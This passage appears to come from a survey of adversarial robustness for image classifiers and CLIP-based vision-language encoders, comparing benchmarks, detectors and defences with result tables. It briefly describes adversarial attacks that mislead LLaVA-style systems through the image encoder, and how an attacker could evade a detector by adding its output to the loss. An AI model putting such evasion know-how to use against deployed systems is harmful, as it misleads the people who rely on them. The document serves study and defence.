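The first penalty favours a few useful weights, since every extra weight adds to the sum. The second favours many small weights, so no single input matters much.

The artificial dataset with one strong feature and 900 weak ones is an extreme case. With an $\ell_1$ budget of 2, an attacker can either change the strong feature from 1 to −1 or move the average of the weak features by only about 0.002.

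| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Maximum norm, 0.2 | $\ell_1$ norm, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Each classifier withstands one attack and fails against the other, and no combination of the two classifiers withstands both. A maximum-norm attack can reverse the weak features of an item labelled +1, producing an input whose strong feature is 1 and whose weak features average about −0.1. An $\ell_1$ attack can produce the same input by reversing the strong feature of an item labelled −1. The classifier can't tell these cases apart, so any label it gives is wrong in one of them. An attacker who can choose between the attacks can therefore hold accuracy to little more than 50%, about the same as random guessing.

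The problem need not be this severe for photographs, and the scores above show that one network can be somewhat robust in all three norms. Still, training against several attacks usually means training on the most damaging one for each image, which leaves the network fewer patterns to rely on than training against any one of them would.

### Distorted shapes, shifted colours and unseen attacks

Attackers can also bend an image slightly or shift its colours. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. None of the models had trained on all nine types, which were changes limited by each of the three norms above, colour shifts, two kinds of spatial distortion, two attacks based on JPEG compression, and changes limited by LPIPS, a distance between images based on a network's internal features.

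Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so the benchmark scores each result relative to a specialist:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of the model under the attack}}{\text{accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack}}$$

The score is the model's accuracy as a percentage of the specialist's, so a model with 40% accuracy scores 80 if the specialist has 50%. The highest average score of any model across all 180 attacks was 67.76. The highest worst-case score was 3.30, so at least one attack reduced each model's accuracy to 3.3% or less, compared with 10% for random guessing.

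Spatial distortions were the hardest attacks to defend against. The best average score for any model was 38.48 against elastic distortion, which warps the image, and 50.35 against an attack that shifts pixels by small distances. These attacks can leave every object recognisable while changing many pixel values by far more than 8/255, because slightly shifting a sharp edge turns dark pixels light.

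Better training data raises a model's average score but not its worst-case score. The leading model trained on three norms with extra images, and the same method without the extra images scored 63.54, about four points lower. When Dai and colleagues added a million generated images to the adversarial training of a ResNet-18, its average score rose significantly but its worst-case score hardly changed. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, perhaps because larger networks overfit to the attacks they train on.

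The models with the best worst-case scores were among the least accurate on clean images, at about 72%. Two of them were trained on LPIPS attacks, and their worst-case scores of 3.30 and 3.04 are too low to be much of an advantage.

More recently, Talluri reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness for state-of-the-art CIFAR-10 models. Talluri also describes a 2025 method that continues adversarial training as new attacks appear and limits how much the logits can change. This helps a network stay robust to earlier attacks, but doesn't guarantee robustness to types of attack it wasn't trained on.

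### Detection and higher resolution

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* objects that detectors easily catch AutoAttack's changes, and doubts that results on small images carry over to larger ones. Its detector computes an image's Fourier transform, which measures how much fine and coarse pattern the image contains, and a simple classifier then labels the image as attacked or not. A white-box version applies the same transform to the network's internal features.

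On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled a standard network on every image, but the white-box detector missed only 0.33% of the attacked images. The version that uses only the image missed 11.00% of attacked ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and 4.33% at 64 × 64, so detection was easier at the higher resolution. At both sizes, however, more than a quarter of the images this version flagged were clean, judging by its published scores.

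The same experiments show how an attacker might get past the white-box detector. Two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, search for very small changes that cause an error. On CIFAR-10, the detector missed 47.00% and 40.67% of their images respectively, little better than chance, even though neither attack was designed to evade it. An attacker could go further by adding the detector's output to the loss, as in the adaptive attack on the defended CLIP model.

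All the networks in these detection tests had standard training, so tiny changes were enough to fool them. An adversarially trained network would force the attacker to make larger changes, which might be easier to detect. Detection and adversarial training could complement each other, but measuring by how much would require an adaptive attack on both together. Croce and colleagues invite such evaluations for RobustBench.

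*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) detects adversarial images by comparing each image's CLIP representation with a fixed set of phrases. CLIP is easy to attack, so a white-box attacker could target the detector and the classifier together.

The concern about resolution has more support. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the most robust ImageNet model kept 58.31% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, whereas the best CIFAR-10 model kept 71.10% at twice that budget. ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes, so the comparison does not isolate image size. But the large gains from generated images on CIFAR-10 also mostly disappeared on ImageNet. Together, these results make CIFAR-10 scores a poor predictor of robustness on larger photographs.

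### Encoders for vision-language models

Many systems that answer questions about images, such as LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder and pass its output to a language model. An attack on the encoder can therefore mislead the whole system. Adversarial training from scratch at CLIP's scale takes a lot of compute, so most defences fine-tune the pretrained encoder on ImageNet.

Two such methods, TeCoA and FARE, are the usual baselines. TeCoA attacks each image and trains the encoder to match the attacked image to the text of its correct label. FARE needs no labels and trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same representation as the original CLIP gives the clean one.

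Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead applied adversarial training to the main training run, using about a billion captioned images. The attack changes each image so that the model matches it with the wrong caption, and the image encoder learns to restore the right match. To limit computation, they started with images of 112 × 112 pixels and two PGD steps, and ended with 336 × 336 pixels and four steps. They kept the text encoder fixed after it had been trained on clean data.

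The table compares the resulting model, ΔCLIP, with the two baselines at 4/255. None of the models was trained on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions.

| Image encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ObjectNet, clean | ObjectNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 71.7% | 0% |
| FARE, tuned at 2/255 | 74.5% | 17.4% | 53.4% | 4.7% |
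| FARE, tuned at 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 43.9% | 9.7% |
| TeCoA, tuned at 2/255 | 80.1% | 35.7% | 47.6% | 9.7% |
| TeCoA, tuned at 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 39.6% | 13.1% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 42.9% |

On ObjectNet, FARE and TeCoA both lose much of their clean accuracy and about 70% of their robust accuracy. Under attacks with a budget of 4/255, a FARE encoder tuned at 2/255 has half the robust accuracy of one tuned at 4/255. ΔCLIP does much better on both datasets, but it is also a larger model trained on different data, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gain.

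Its 60.0% on ImageNet would also exceed the 58.31% of the best specialised classifier in Xie and colleagues' tests, without training on ImageNet labels. This comparison is uncertain because the results table gives the budget but not the attack.

Other recent work also attributes the poor transfer to narrow fine-tuning. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that training on a single classification dataset departs too far from CLIP's original training, which weakens the encoder and prevents its robustness from transferring to other data. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) replaces TeCoA's fixed phrase for each class with richer descriptions, so that the training attacks depend less on exact wording. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average gain of 6.4 points over FARE across 15 datasets, but with a perturbation limit of 1/255,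 an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

The highest score at that small budget comes with weaker evidence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, leave CLIP's encoders unchanged and train small additional networks that adjust the image and text inputs to each other. At test time, the method combines predictions from 32 randomly altered views of the image. These are average accuracies over ten datasets, with attacks of ten PGD steps at 1/255:

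| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.60% | 2.29% |
| FARE | 48.55% | 17.39% |
| TeCoA | 34.01% | 20.88% |
| PMG-AFT, another fine-tuning method | 36.03% | 22.97% |
| Closed-loop prompting | 59.99% | 52.77% |

The baselines in this comparison are weak. Liu and colleagues' version of TeCoA has 18.89% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 1/255, whereas the larger version in Wang, Xie and colleagues' table has 42.5% at 4/255.

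A bigger concern is that the new method's robustness falls sharply when the attack is run more times. On photographs of pets at 1/255, going from one PGD run to eight lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 54.9%. On a set of textures, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 37.8%. Such large drops suggest that the main comparison, which uses a single run, greatly overstates robustness. Liu and colleagues also report results under AutoAttack, but their version contains only two forms of Auto-PGD and omits FAB and Square Attack. They also tested an attack that averages gradients over four random draws, which is a better check for a randomised defence, though four draws may be too few.

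Robust image encoders can also help the larger systems built on them. Wang, Xie and colleagues connected ΔCLIP to LLaVA's language model and trained the combined system on images altered to make it predict the wrong next word. Compared with earlier defences, robustness rose by about 30 points for captioning images and 20 for answering questions. The same training failed completely with the original CLIP encoder. Attacks on the defended system sometimes drew words into the image, which suggests that fooling it required a visible, meaningful change.

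A robust image encoder still leaves the text input open to attack. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder as well, which raised accuracy under text attacks by more than 9.9 points for every model and dataset in one set of tests.
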